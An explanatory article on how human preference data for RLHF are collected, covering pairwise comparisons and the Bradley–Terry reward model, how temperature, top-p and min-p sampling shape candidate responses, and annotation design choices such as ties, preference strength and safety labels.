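# Collecting human preferences over sampled language model outputs: pairwise comparison, ranking and decoding diversity

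## What preference data are and how a reward model uses them

Preference data are records of people's judgments about which of several outputs of a machine-learning system is better. For a language model, one record usually holds a prompt (the text the model responds to), two or more responses, and a note of which one an annotator preferred. Developers collect thousands of these records and use them to train the model further, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They need human judgments because nobody can write a formula that reliably tells a helpful reply or a faithful summary from a poor one. Lambert (2026) adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people are asked to judge answers instead of writing them partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

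### One record, from prompt to triple

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI gathered almost 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post printed in the paper, a 20-year-old man writes that he has his first ever date the next day. He and a girl he met at a festival a few days earlier are going to cycle to the beach, and he asks what to bring and what to do there. The language model must summarize this in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for someone who will never read the post.

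The summaries come from a *policy*, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) defines this distribution using the probability the model gives each possible next token, given all the preceding text. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A program generates a response by drawing one token at a time from the model's next-token probabilities, so two responses to the same prompt will usually differ, giving an annotator something to compare.

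Each response that an annotator has to judge for the same prompt is a *candidate*. For example, Stiennon and colleagues print these two candidates for the beach post. Summary A mentions the first ever date, the cycling, the request for tips and the nerves. Summary B mentions the beach, the girl he met a few days ago and the questions about what to bring and do, but leaves out that this is a first date. Summary A came from a policy already trained on human feedback, and Summary B came from one that had only imitated human-written summaries. The project normally drew candidates from a mix of sources, including the current policy, the initial policy, the human-written summaries and several baselines.

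If the annotator picks A, the database gains one triple: the post, A as the *chosen* response, and B as the *rejected* one. The triple doesn't record how long the annotator hesitated, how much better A seemed, or why. As Lambert points out, the chosen response is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and both candidates may be correct or both incorrect.

### Comparisons, rankings, ratings and agreement

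The annotator here made a *pairwise comparison*, a judgment of which of two candidates is better. Developers could instead show the annotator four summaries and ask for only the best one (a single choice from K, with K = 4) or for all four in order (a *ranking*). They could also ask for a *rating*, a score on a fixed scale without direct comparison, such as 5 out of 7 for A alone.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes projects that collected choices from pairs, choices from larger groups, and scores together with rankings. It notes that developers often reduced these data to chosen and rejected pairs before training, which discards much of the variety. For example, scores of 5 and 3 for two summaries of the same post become one triple of post, chosen summary and rejected summary. Scores of 5 and 4 would produce the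 same triple, so the size of the difference is lost.

The usual measure of consistency between people is the *agreement rate*, which is how often two people give the same judgment on the same candidates. In the summary project, the hired annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers, who had defined the task, agreed with one another 73% of the time. Both figures are about midway between full agreement and the 50% expected from random guessing on pairs. The agreement rate also depends on the number of options. Ziegler and colleagues showed four candidates at once and agreed among themselves on about 60% of the items in two of their tasks, where random guessing would give 25%.

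### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

A triple orders the responses but does not give them the numerical scores that later training requires. The *reward model* takes a prompt and one response and returns such a score. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from their fine-tuned summarisation model. They added a linear layer with random starting weights that outputs one number, then trained the result on the comparisons.

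The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a general method for paired comparisons. Every item has a strength greater than zero, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score, the scores can take any value, negative ones included. With *a* and *b* for the scores of A and B:

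P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = σ(a − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Let A score 2 and B score 1. Then e² is about 7.39, e¹ is about 2.72, and A wins with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. A gap of 2 points gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%, while equal scores give an even chance. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points likewise predicts who will win. (The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to whole rankings.)

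Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people made come out as probable. For each triple the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

With the scores above, a record in which the annotator chose A has a loss of −log 0.73, or about 0.31 (using natural logarithms). If the annotator had chosen B, the loss would be −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training shifts the two scores in favour of the chosen response, in proportion to the probability that the model had assigned to the other outcome. The shift is therefore 0.27 of the maximum if the annotator chose A and 0.73 if the annotator chose B. If many annotators compare A with B and 73% of them choose A, these shifts cancel out when A's score is about 1 point higher than B's. The gap between the scores therefore estimates the log-odds that people will prefer A.

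This formula makes several assumptions. It gives each response a single strength, regardless of who is judging, so a 73% win rate produces the same loss whether every annotator wavers or 73 in a hundred firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. (This win rate is unrelated to the agreement rate above. Two annotators who each independently pick A with 73% probability agree only 61% of the time.) The formula also assumes that score differences add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. Human choices need not follow this rule. Lambert and colleagues warn that measured preferences may not even be transitive, so people could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Lambert's textbook calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation that often works well, which seems a fair description.

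Christiano and colleagues changed one of these assumptions by supposing that annotators answer at random in 10% of cases. People make careless errors at a more or less constant rate, however obvious the answer, but in the plain formula the chance that the lower-scoring response wins shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores grows. At a gap of 10 points, a single misclick therefore adds about 10 to the loss. With the 10% assumption, no response can have more than a 95% chance of winning, and the same misclick adds at most about 3.

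### Comparisons fix differences and leave levels open

Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives A 102 and B 101. The gap is still 1, so A still wins 73% of the time. In general, (a + c) − (b + c) = a − b, so adding a constant to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss. Two reward models whose scores differ by the same constant everywhere therefore fit the data equally well, and no number of further comparisons could distinguish them.

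The constant added to the scores can also differ from prompt to prompt. Both candidates in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding 100 to the score of every summary of the beach post and subtracting 50 from the score of every summary of another post would not change any predicted choice. A trained network will give some level to each prompt, because it uses the same weights for all of them, but the comparisons do not determine that level. If a summary of one post scores 2 and a summary of another scores 1, the difference is weak evidence that the first summary is better.

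Developers therefore set the zero by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread because, they wrote, the data leave the position of the rewards "underdetermined". Ziegler and colleagues set the average to 0 and the variance to 1 over responses from the original language model. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. A positive score then means a score above that average, but this meaning comes from the human-written summaries and not from the annotators' choices.

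Unlike a pairwise comparison, a rating records how good a summary is. An annotator who rates summary A 2 out of 7 and summary B 1 out of 7 has judged both to be bad, but the triple (post, A, B) records only that A was preferred.

### Why early projects asked for comparisons anyway

The early projects collected comparisons, which don't record how good each output is, because people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors marked the better clip, taking three to five seconds on average. The researchers chose this design mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, especially for the robots. Ziegler and colleagues, who applied the method to text, report in a footnote that people in early experiments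 had trouble making consistent fine-grained distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were "almost as useful" as absolute scores.

This is thin evidence about human annotators. Neither paper quantifies how inconsistent the scores were. Ziegler and colleagues were referring to *fine-grained* numbers, so we don't know how people would do on a coarse scale of five or seven points. "Almost as useful" also implies that a reliable score would have been slightly more useful than a comparison, so the choice of comparisons rested on the assumption that people could not supply reliable scores.

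Christiano and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from scores, replacing the human annotator with a program that knew the true reward of every clip. In one condition the program reported which of two clips was better. In the other it reported each clip's true total reward, which the reward model had to predict directly. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though the totals were perfectly accurate. The researchers attribute this to the rewards varying widely in size, which makes the totals hard to fit, while comparisons smooth out the variation. On the Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither signal was consistently better. Comparisons therefore had a second advantage, even with a perfectly consistent annotator, but it depended on rewards of very uneven size, which a scale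 from 1 to 7 does not produce.

Stiennon and colleagues also chose comparisons for training, citing recent work by others in support. They still used ratings to find out *how* their summaries had improved. Annotators scored single summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, levels that pairwise choices could not have measured. Most measurements of how the two formats differ on language-model responses came later.

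### What the scores are for

A trained reward model can score responses that no person has read. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues ran 2 million sampled responses through this loop, using reward models trained on 5,000 human choices for their simplest tasks and 60,000 for summarisation. In the Reddit project, people preferred the summaries of a model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. A simpler use, known as best-of-N sampling, is to draw several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. The scores' lack of a fixed zero doesn't matter here, since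 all the responses answer the same prompt. Other methods skip the reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization, trains the policy directly on the same chosen and rejected pairs. Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem more simply.

All of these methods start from records like the one about the beach, and two decisions shape such a record before training begins. The first is how to generate the candidates, including which policy they come from, what sampling settings are used, and how much they differ. If A and B had been nearly identical, the annotator would have had little basis for choosing between them. The second is how people judge the candidates, either two at a time or several together, and by choosing, ranking or scoring them.

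## How temperature and nucleus sampling produce the candidates

A program generates a response one token at a time. At each step, the language model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks an end marker or reaches a length limit. The rule for picking a token is called the *decoding method*, and developers can change it without retraining the model.

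Greedy decoding, the simplest rule, always picks the most probable token. The same prompt then leads to the same first token, which leads to the same second token, and so on to the same response. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, tested their trained models with greedy decoding for this reason, since it removes random variation from the results. For collecting preferences this is a defect. Four greedy summaries of the beach post from one policy would be four copies of the same text, and the annotator would have nothing to compare. (Mixing model versions is another way to vary the candidates.)

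Developers therefore let the program draw each token at random, according to its probability. In *independent sampling*, the program draws each candidate without regard to the others. Temperature and truncation settings control how much the draws vary. Temperature reshapes the probabilities, and truncation removes the least likely tokens.

### Temperature

If the logits are u₁, u₂ and so on, then at temperature t the probability of token i is

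pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

At temperature t = 1, tokens are sampled from the model's own probabilities. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the logits, which favours the likely tokens, and as t approaches 0 the method becomes greedy decoding. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps. Raising each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/t and then dividing by the sum of the results gives the same distribution without using the logits.

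Suppose only five tokens are possible at some step, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. (GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.) Temperature 0.7 changes these probabilities to about 0.63, 0.17, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.02, so the first token goes from 2.5 to 3.7 times as likely as the second. The order of the tokens stays the same at every temperature, and no token's probability falls to zero.

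### Top-k and nucleus sampling

Truncation sets some tokens' probabilities to zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and samples from the result. With k = 2 in the example, the first two tokens remain, with probabilities of 0.5/0.7 = 0.714 and 0.2/0.7 = 0.286.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed nucleus sampling, or top-p, because no single k suits every step. Their rule keeps the smallest set of tokens V for which

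Σ P(x) ≥ p, summed over the tokens x in V

and divides each remaining probability by the total for the set. To find the set, the program goes down the list from the most likely token and stops as soon as the running total reaches p. With p = 0.8 the running totals in the example are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.85, so it keeps three tokens. Dividing by 0.85 gives them probabilities of 0.588, 0.235 and 0.176.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives a model's next-token probabilities for two prompts that show why a fixed k causes trouble. The first is an unfinished sentence explaining that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, and the model gives "light" 98.3%. The second is a fantasy story that breaks off after "The battle that ensued", where the model gives "was" 70.3%, "lasted" 9.5%, "between" 6.2% and "left" 4.5%. With p = 0.9, nucleus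 sampling keeps only "light" for the rainbow and all four of these tokens for the battle. Top-k with k = 4 would keep the same four for the battle, but for the rainbow it would also keep "water", which makes the sentence false.

Developers often combine temperature with top-p, and the order of the two steps can change which tokens remain. In the five-token example, with temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, applying temperature first leaves three tokens, because the three most likely already hold 91% of the probability. Truncating first leaves four. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, notes that llama.cpp, a program for running open models, truncates first by default. In his tests, the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0.

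### From one token to a whole response

For a comparison, it matters how often two independent draws differ. The chance that both draws give the same token is the sum of the squared token probabilities. For the unmodified example, this is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.325.

| Setting | Probabilities of the five tokens | Chance that two draws match |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.3 | 0.43, 0.21, 0.17, 0.12, 0.07 | 0.27 |
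| No change | 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.325 |
| Top-p 0.8 | 0.588, 0.235, 0.176, 0, 0 | 0.43 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.63, 0.17, 0.11, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.9 | 0.69, 0.19, 0.12, 0, 0 | 0.53 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.714, 0.286, 0, 0, 0 | 0.59 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Greedy decoding | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

Top-p 0.8 and temperature 0.7 raise the chance of a match by almost the same amount. Top-p excludes the last two tokens and leaves the ratios between the others unchanged, whereas temperature changes all the ratios without excluding any token.

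A response is sampled one token at a time, and two responses are identical only if the draws match at every step. The chance of a match varies widely between steps. With the probabilities from Nguyen and colleagues' two prompts, two draws match 97% of the time after the rainbow text and 51% of the time after the battle text. Responses therefore tend to separate at steps where several continuations are plausible. If the chance of a match were 97% at every step, two responses would still be identical 48% of the time after 24 tokens, 10% of the time after 75, and almost never after 500.

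Once two responses diverge, they usually stay different, because the model computes each later probability from all the text so far. If one summary of the beach post opens with the date and another with the bicycles, the program draws the later tokens of each summary from different distributions, and a single early token can determine which facts fit within the length limit. But the two summaries may still make the same points in different words.

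Some examples from Ziegler and colleagues show how much candidates differ at temperature 0.7. In one excerpt, Pearl and her companions walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. In the original model's first continuation, Pearl introduces herself and her friend Mike. In the second, someone asks to speak to the police officer, and in the third, someone offers help and gets a muddled reply. Annotators had to choose the most positive and happy continuation, and these differences gave them a little basis for choosing, but not much.

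### How Holtzman and colleagues tested nucleus sampling

In 2019 many researchers generated text by searching for the most probable response, usually with beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. Holtzman and colleagues showed that this produces loops in open-ended text. Given a news item about unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 with beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, so the loop continues.

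Sampling from the full distribution avoids the loops but sometimes picks very unlikely tokens. There are tens of thousands of these, each with a tiny probability, but their combined probability is noticeable. If it were only 1% per step, a 200-token passage would have an 87% chance of containing at least one, and the model would then have to continue from strange text. One of the paper's samples contains the invented word "umidauda", apparently the name of a bird species.

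To compare the methods, Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large and measured four things that bear on quality and diversity:

- *Perplexity* is, roughly, the number of equally likely tokens that would make the text as hard to predict as it was. The researchers wanted a value near that of human text, which is neither very predictable nor very surprising.
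- *Self-BLEU* measures how many word sequences a passage shares with the other passages. Lower values mean more diversity.
- *Repetition* is the share of passages that end in a loop.
- *HUSE* combines the model's probability for a text with people's judgments of how typical it seems, and tests whether a classifier can tell machine text from human text. Higher is better. For each method, 20 annotators judged each of 200 passages, 4,000 judgments in all.

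| Method | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Repetition | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 0.44 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
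| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Nucleus sampling performed best overall, narrowly ahead of top-k with a very large k. However, its HUSE score of 0.97 is for a slightly modified version of the method. Truncation gives most tokens a probability of zero, which pushed the scores of both truncated methods to nearly zero even though people liked the text. The researchers therefore mixed in the original distribution with a weight of 0.1 before computing the score.

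The results have two other limits for someone collecting preferences. Self-BLEU measures variety across a whole collection of passages rather than the difference between the two or four responses an annotator sees together. The results also come from GPT-2 Large, a small model that was not trained on instructions or human feedback. Its repetition increased sharply at temperatures below 0.9, whereas developers now routinely run instruction-trained models at 0.6 or 0.7.

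### Newer truncation rules

Top-p works less well at high temperatures. A high temperature flattens the distribution, so the program goes further down the list before the running total reaches p. At temperature 3, the probability of "light" in the rainbow sentence falls from 98.3% to 34.4%. Top-p with p = 0.9 raises it only to 38.2% and keeps "water", "sunshine" and a long list of even less likely words.

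Nguyen and colleagues proposed min-p to fix this. The rule keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability:

keep x if P(x) ≥ p_base × P(most likely token)

Nguyen and colleagues recommend a min-p fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. With that setting, only "light" (80.9%) and "sunlight" (19.1%) remain in the rainbow sentence at temperature 3. In the five-token example the cut-off lies between 0.025 and 0.05, so all five tokens remain and the chance of a match is still 0.325. Using Mistral 7B, a small open model, they measured 18.4% accuracy on school mathematics problems with min-p at temperature 1.5, against 0.7% with top-p. At temperature 0.7 top-p did slightly better, at 36.1% against 35.2%. They also reported that people preferred min-p's text for quality and diversity.

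The claim that people rate min-p higher did not hold up well. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the published data and found that the original analysis had left out a third of the human scores, those for plain sampling without truncation. They compared min-p with plain sampling and with top-p, on quality and on diversity, at three temperatures. After correction for the number of tests, min-p was significantly better in 1 of the 12 comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues ran a new human study in response. Schaeffer and colleagues report that min-p beat the other methods in that study only under conditions where its own quality and diversity scores were lower than under other conditions. They also ran the mathematics test on several model families, tuning every method equally, and min-p's advantage largely disappeared.

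Other methods also adapt the cut-off to each step but use a different formula. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) argues that min-p's cut-off is based only on the most likely token's probability and ignores the shape of the rest of the distribution. *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) uses the whole distribution and has no parameter to set. Its cut-off is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is also the chance that two draws match. In the five-token example this is 0.325, so only the first token remains and two candidates would always agree at this step, even at a temperature of 2. When all the remaining options are equally likely, the rule keeps them all.

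For creative writing, Tan and colleagues had an AI judge compare each method with plain sampling at temperature 1 on 100 prompts. With Llama-2-7B at temperature 1, top-p won 62% of the comparisons and p-less won 55%. At temperature 2, top-p won none and p-less won 66%. Human evaluators of the Llama-2-7B stories broadly agreed with the AI judge. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) presents another rule, designed to keep the same tokens at any temperature, and tests it at temperatures up to 10.

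Almost all the large gains occur at temperatures that developers rarely use. Defaults mostly fall between 0.6 and 1.0. La Rosa tested 13 open models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters across that range and just above it, using school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and compared the truncation rules on ten of them. Six of the ten held their accuracy as the temperature rose, and on these no rule improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. Almost every difference was within 3 points, although with only 50 questions per task, a gain of up to 9 points remained possible. At 1.3, where other models had collapsed, every rule helped, and the best one for each task restored accuracy to within 6 points of its level at 0.7. Truncation seems to limit the damage that high temperature does to accuracy. La Rosa did not test open-ended writing or measure diversity, so his results don't show which rule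 gives annotators the most useful candidates.

### Settings that preference projects have reported

Ziegler et al. and Haldar et al. both report how they sampled their candidates. A dash in the table means the project reported no sampling setting other than temperature.

| Project | Task or generator | Temperature | Top-p | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Positive or descriptive continuations | 0.7 | – | People |
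| Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.7 | – | People |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries of news articles | 0.5 | – | People |
| Haldar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.25 | 0.90 | AI reward model |
| Haldar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, "balanced" | 0.70 | 0.90 | AI reward model |
| Haldar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, "diverse" | 1.00 | 0.95 | AI reward model |
| Haldar and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.90 | AI reward model |
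| Haldar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.80 | 0.95 | AI reward model |

Ziegler and colleagues lowered the temperature to improve the quality of the samples. They divided the logits by the temperature inside the model, so the policy began reinforcement learning with the same sharpened distribution that had produced the first candidates. They also filtered what annotators saw. A continuation had to contain a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens, and a summary had to contain a line break between its 55th and 75th. They discarded samples that failed and cut the others off at the full stop or line break. Such filters affect the candidates as much as a decoding setting does, because they remove every response that would have continued past the token range without a break.

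Haldar and colleagues took one response from each of their five generators for every prompt, and a reward model ranked the five. Two of the generators are the same Qwen2.5-7B model at different settings, so comparing them gives a rough test of how much extra randomness lowers response quality. The "balanced" version ranked first for 22% of the prompts and last for 3%, compared with 16% and 5% for the "diverse" version. The diverse version therefore did slightly worse, though people may rank the responses differently from the reward model. Both temperature and top-p changed between the two versions, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

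### Between near-duplicates and broken text

Low settings make the candidates too similar. At temperature 0.25 in the five-token example, two draws match 93% of the time. If every step were like this one, two responses would first differ at about the 15th token on average, by which point the subject of a short summary is already set. Similar candidates are also hard to judge consistently. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between their annotators to pairs of similar outputs, which were common because the candidates came from a single policy.

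At high settings the text itself degenerates, often suddenly. Between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, six of La Rosa's 13 models lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six models lost accuracy because they more often ran on to the token limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. An AI labeller read a sample of the responses without knowing the temperature. It classed all of Llama-3.1-8B's cut-off responses in the sample as degenerate at 1.3, and as coherent but too long at 0.7. An annotator can easily reject a degenerate candidate, but that choice gives little information about what makes one coherent response better than another.

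The temperature at which a model fails depends on the model and its training. Hermes-3, which a different developer trained from the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B, lost 19 points where Llama-3.1-8B lost 38. A temperature that gives good candidates from one policy may be too high for another, even within the same model family.

The best temperature also depends on length, because longer responses are less likely to be identical but more likely to contain a disastrous token. Suppose two draws match 99% of the time at each step, and the program picks a disastrous token once in 1,000 steps. Two continuations of 24 tokens, the length that Ziegler and colleagues used, would then be identical 79% of the time, and each would have only a 2% chance of containing a disastrous token. Responses of 1,536 tokens, the maximum that Haldar and colleagues allowed, would practically never be identical, but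 78% of them would contain at least one such token. By this reasoning, short responses have more need of a higher temperature and can tolerate it better. La Rosa's results are consistent with longer responses tolerating it less well, since the three models that he ran up to temperature 2.0 all collapsed at lower temperatures on the task with the longer answers.

No formula gives the right setting. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes the usual procedure as ad hoc experimentation for each application. La Rosa's work suggests a check that needs no annotators, which is to generate responses at several temperatures and count how many reach the token limit or lack the required format. In his tests, this identified the fragile models every time. However, it finds only the upper limit for temperature. Counting broken responses doesn't show whether the intact ones differ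 in ways that matter to people, and a higher temperature can vary the wording a great deal while the values expressed stay much the same.

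## Comparing two responses: what the annotator sees and what is recorded

Every project can reduce a pairwise comparison to the same kind of triple, but the steps before it and the amount of detail developers record along the way vary a good deal.

### From the prompt to the choice

Some projects give annotators a prompt and others ask them to write one. Stiennon and colleagues used existing Reddit posts. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained its chat models on more than a million comparisons. Annotators wrote their own prompts and then chose between responses from two versions of the model. Meta's researchers preferred pairwise comparison mainly to collect a wider variety of prompts, presumably because an annotator who reads only two responses gets to the next prompt sooner.

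Before reading the post, annotators in the summary project read each summary alone and wrote a "naive interpretation" of what it meant. Summary B of the beach post, for example, gives no indication that this is a first date, and an annotator who already knows the post can fill that gap without noticing it. Stiennon and colleagues report from experience that this step helped bring out ambiguities, but they give no measurement.

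The summary project's instructions listed six criteria, roughly in order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. They gave no fixed rule for trading one against another, so annotators had to learn how to do this from practice and feedback. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used looser criteria at Anthropic, asking crowdworkers for the more helpful and honest response and largely leaving them to decide what that meant. They did not expect much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Anthropic's researchers agreed with these crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in the summary project. The tasks and the training of annotators also differed, so the looser criteria may explain only part of the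 gap.

Clear criteria do not settle every case. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a post by a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14. She also worries about offending her future mother-in-law and about her bridal party. Summary A covers the bridal party but includes the claim that she doubts whether to try on dresses, which she never quite says. Summary B is accurate but covers only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four annotators chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this example because it was hard, and it shows that a single annotator's choice can be weak evidence of which summary is better when accuracy and coverage conflict.

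### Comparisons inside a conversation

In Anthropic's project, a crowdworker chatted with the model and saw two possible responses at each of the model's turns. The response the crowdworker picked became part of the conversation, and the crowdworker then wrote the next message. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Each comparison can become a separate training record whose "prompt" is the whole conversation up to that point.

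Each choice therefore also affects later prompts. When crowdworkers looked for helpful responses, the conversation tended to improve. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, so the conversation tended to get worse. (A developer training for harmlessness has to treat the picked response as the rejected one.) Bai and colleagues believe this difference made it harder to train one model to be both helpful and harmless. They advise others to carry the better response forward instead.

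The person who writes the prompts in such a conversation also judges the responses. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert asks whether these should be different people, since prompt writers may reward a model for agreeing with them. But he considers separating the roles impractical, because the writer would have to wait while someone else judged every turn.

### Forced choices, ties and pairs where both are bad

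A forced choice produces a usable record from every pair. But when the two responses are equally good, the annotator has to pick one more or less at random, and the resulting triple looks the same as one from an obvious case. These random choices cancel out when many people judge the same pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgment per pair, because this gave them the most comparisons, so the random choices had to cancel out across many similar pairs instead.

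Allowing ties avoids these arbitrary choices, but it also lets annotators skip a careful reading. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, left the option out to encourage annotators to look more closely at small differences, though some still wrote in their comments that the two responses were equal. Touvron and colleagues forced a choice when they collected training data but offered "About the same" when they evaluated finished models. That makes sense, because an evaluation has to report how often two models do equally well.

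A tie also doesn't show whether both responses are excellent or both are useless. Wang and colleagues therefore let annotators mark that neither response was valid. In one of their examples, the question is what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The responses give 8 pm and 10 pm, but the correct answer is 4 or 5 am the next day. A forced choice would have made one of these wrong answers the "chosen" response.

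Such pairs were common in Meta's safety data. The researchers recorded whether each response was safe, as well as which one the annotator preferred. After they excluded pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, both responses were safe in 47% of the pairs, only the preferred one was safe in 18%, and both were unsafe in 35%. The preferences alone would not have shown that the chosen responses in this last group were unsafe.

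Such labels supply some of the information about absolute quality that comparisons lack. Touvron and colleagues added a term to their safety reward model's loss to train the model to separate safe from unsafe responses. With a fixed cut-off score, the model then caught 90.4% of the unsafe responses, up from 73.0%. Its accuracy at predicting which response people preferred rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. The labels mainly made scores more comparable across prompts.

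### Recording the strength of a preference

Many projects ask annotators how strongly they prefer the better response, or how confident they are in their choice. The first question is about the responses and the second is about the annotator, who can be quite sure that one summary is slightly better. People probably answer the two questions similarly, though.

| Project | Options for the choice | Tie? | Also recorded | Used in training |
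|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 9-point scale of confidence that A or B is better | Yes, at the midpoint | Naive interpretations | Which summary won |
| Bai and colleagues | 8 points, four on each side | No | Optional notes and a rating of the conversation | Which response won, without the weakest preferences |
| Touvron and colleagues | Significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure | No | Safety of both responses (safety data only) | Which response won, and how strongly |
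| Wang and colleagues | Much better, better or slightly better, on either side | No, but "neither response is valid" | Ratings of each response, written reasons | Which response won, and how strongly |

Lambert describes Anthropic's scale as having eight points. Bai and colleagues report letting crowdworkers indicate the strength of each preference, keeping only comparisons stronger than the weakest level, and weighting these equally. On an eight-point scale, this means discarding comparisons rated at the two middle points and ignoring differences in strength among the other six.

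Annotators need to know what each level means, because otherwise one person may call "better" what another calls "slightly better". Wang and colleagues told theirs to use "slightly better" only when the two responses were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. "Much better" applied, for example, when one answer was correct and the other was not. Stiennon and colleagues handled this problem after collection by calculating a separate threshold for each annotator, above which that person's choices should match the researchers' 80% of the time.

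### The design of HelpSteer2-Preference

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent public source. One dataset in that series, HelpSteer2-Preference, records annotators' judgments in unusual detail. Annotators first rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose one of six degrees of preference, recorded as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 3, or marked both responses as invalid, and explained the choice in their own words.

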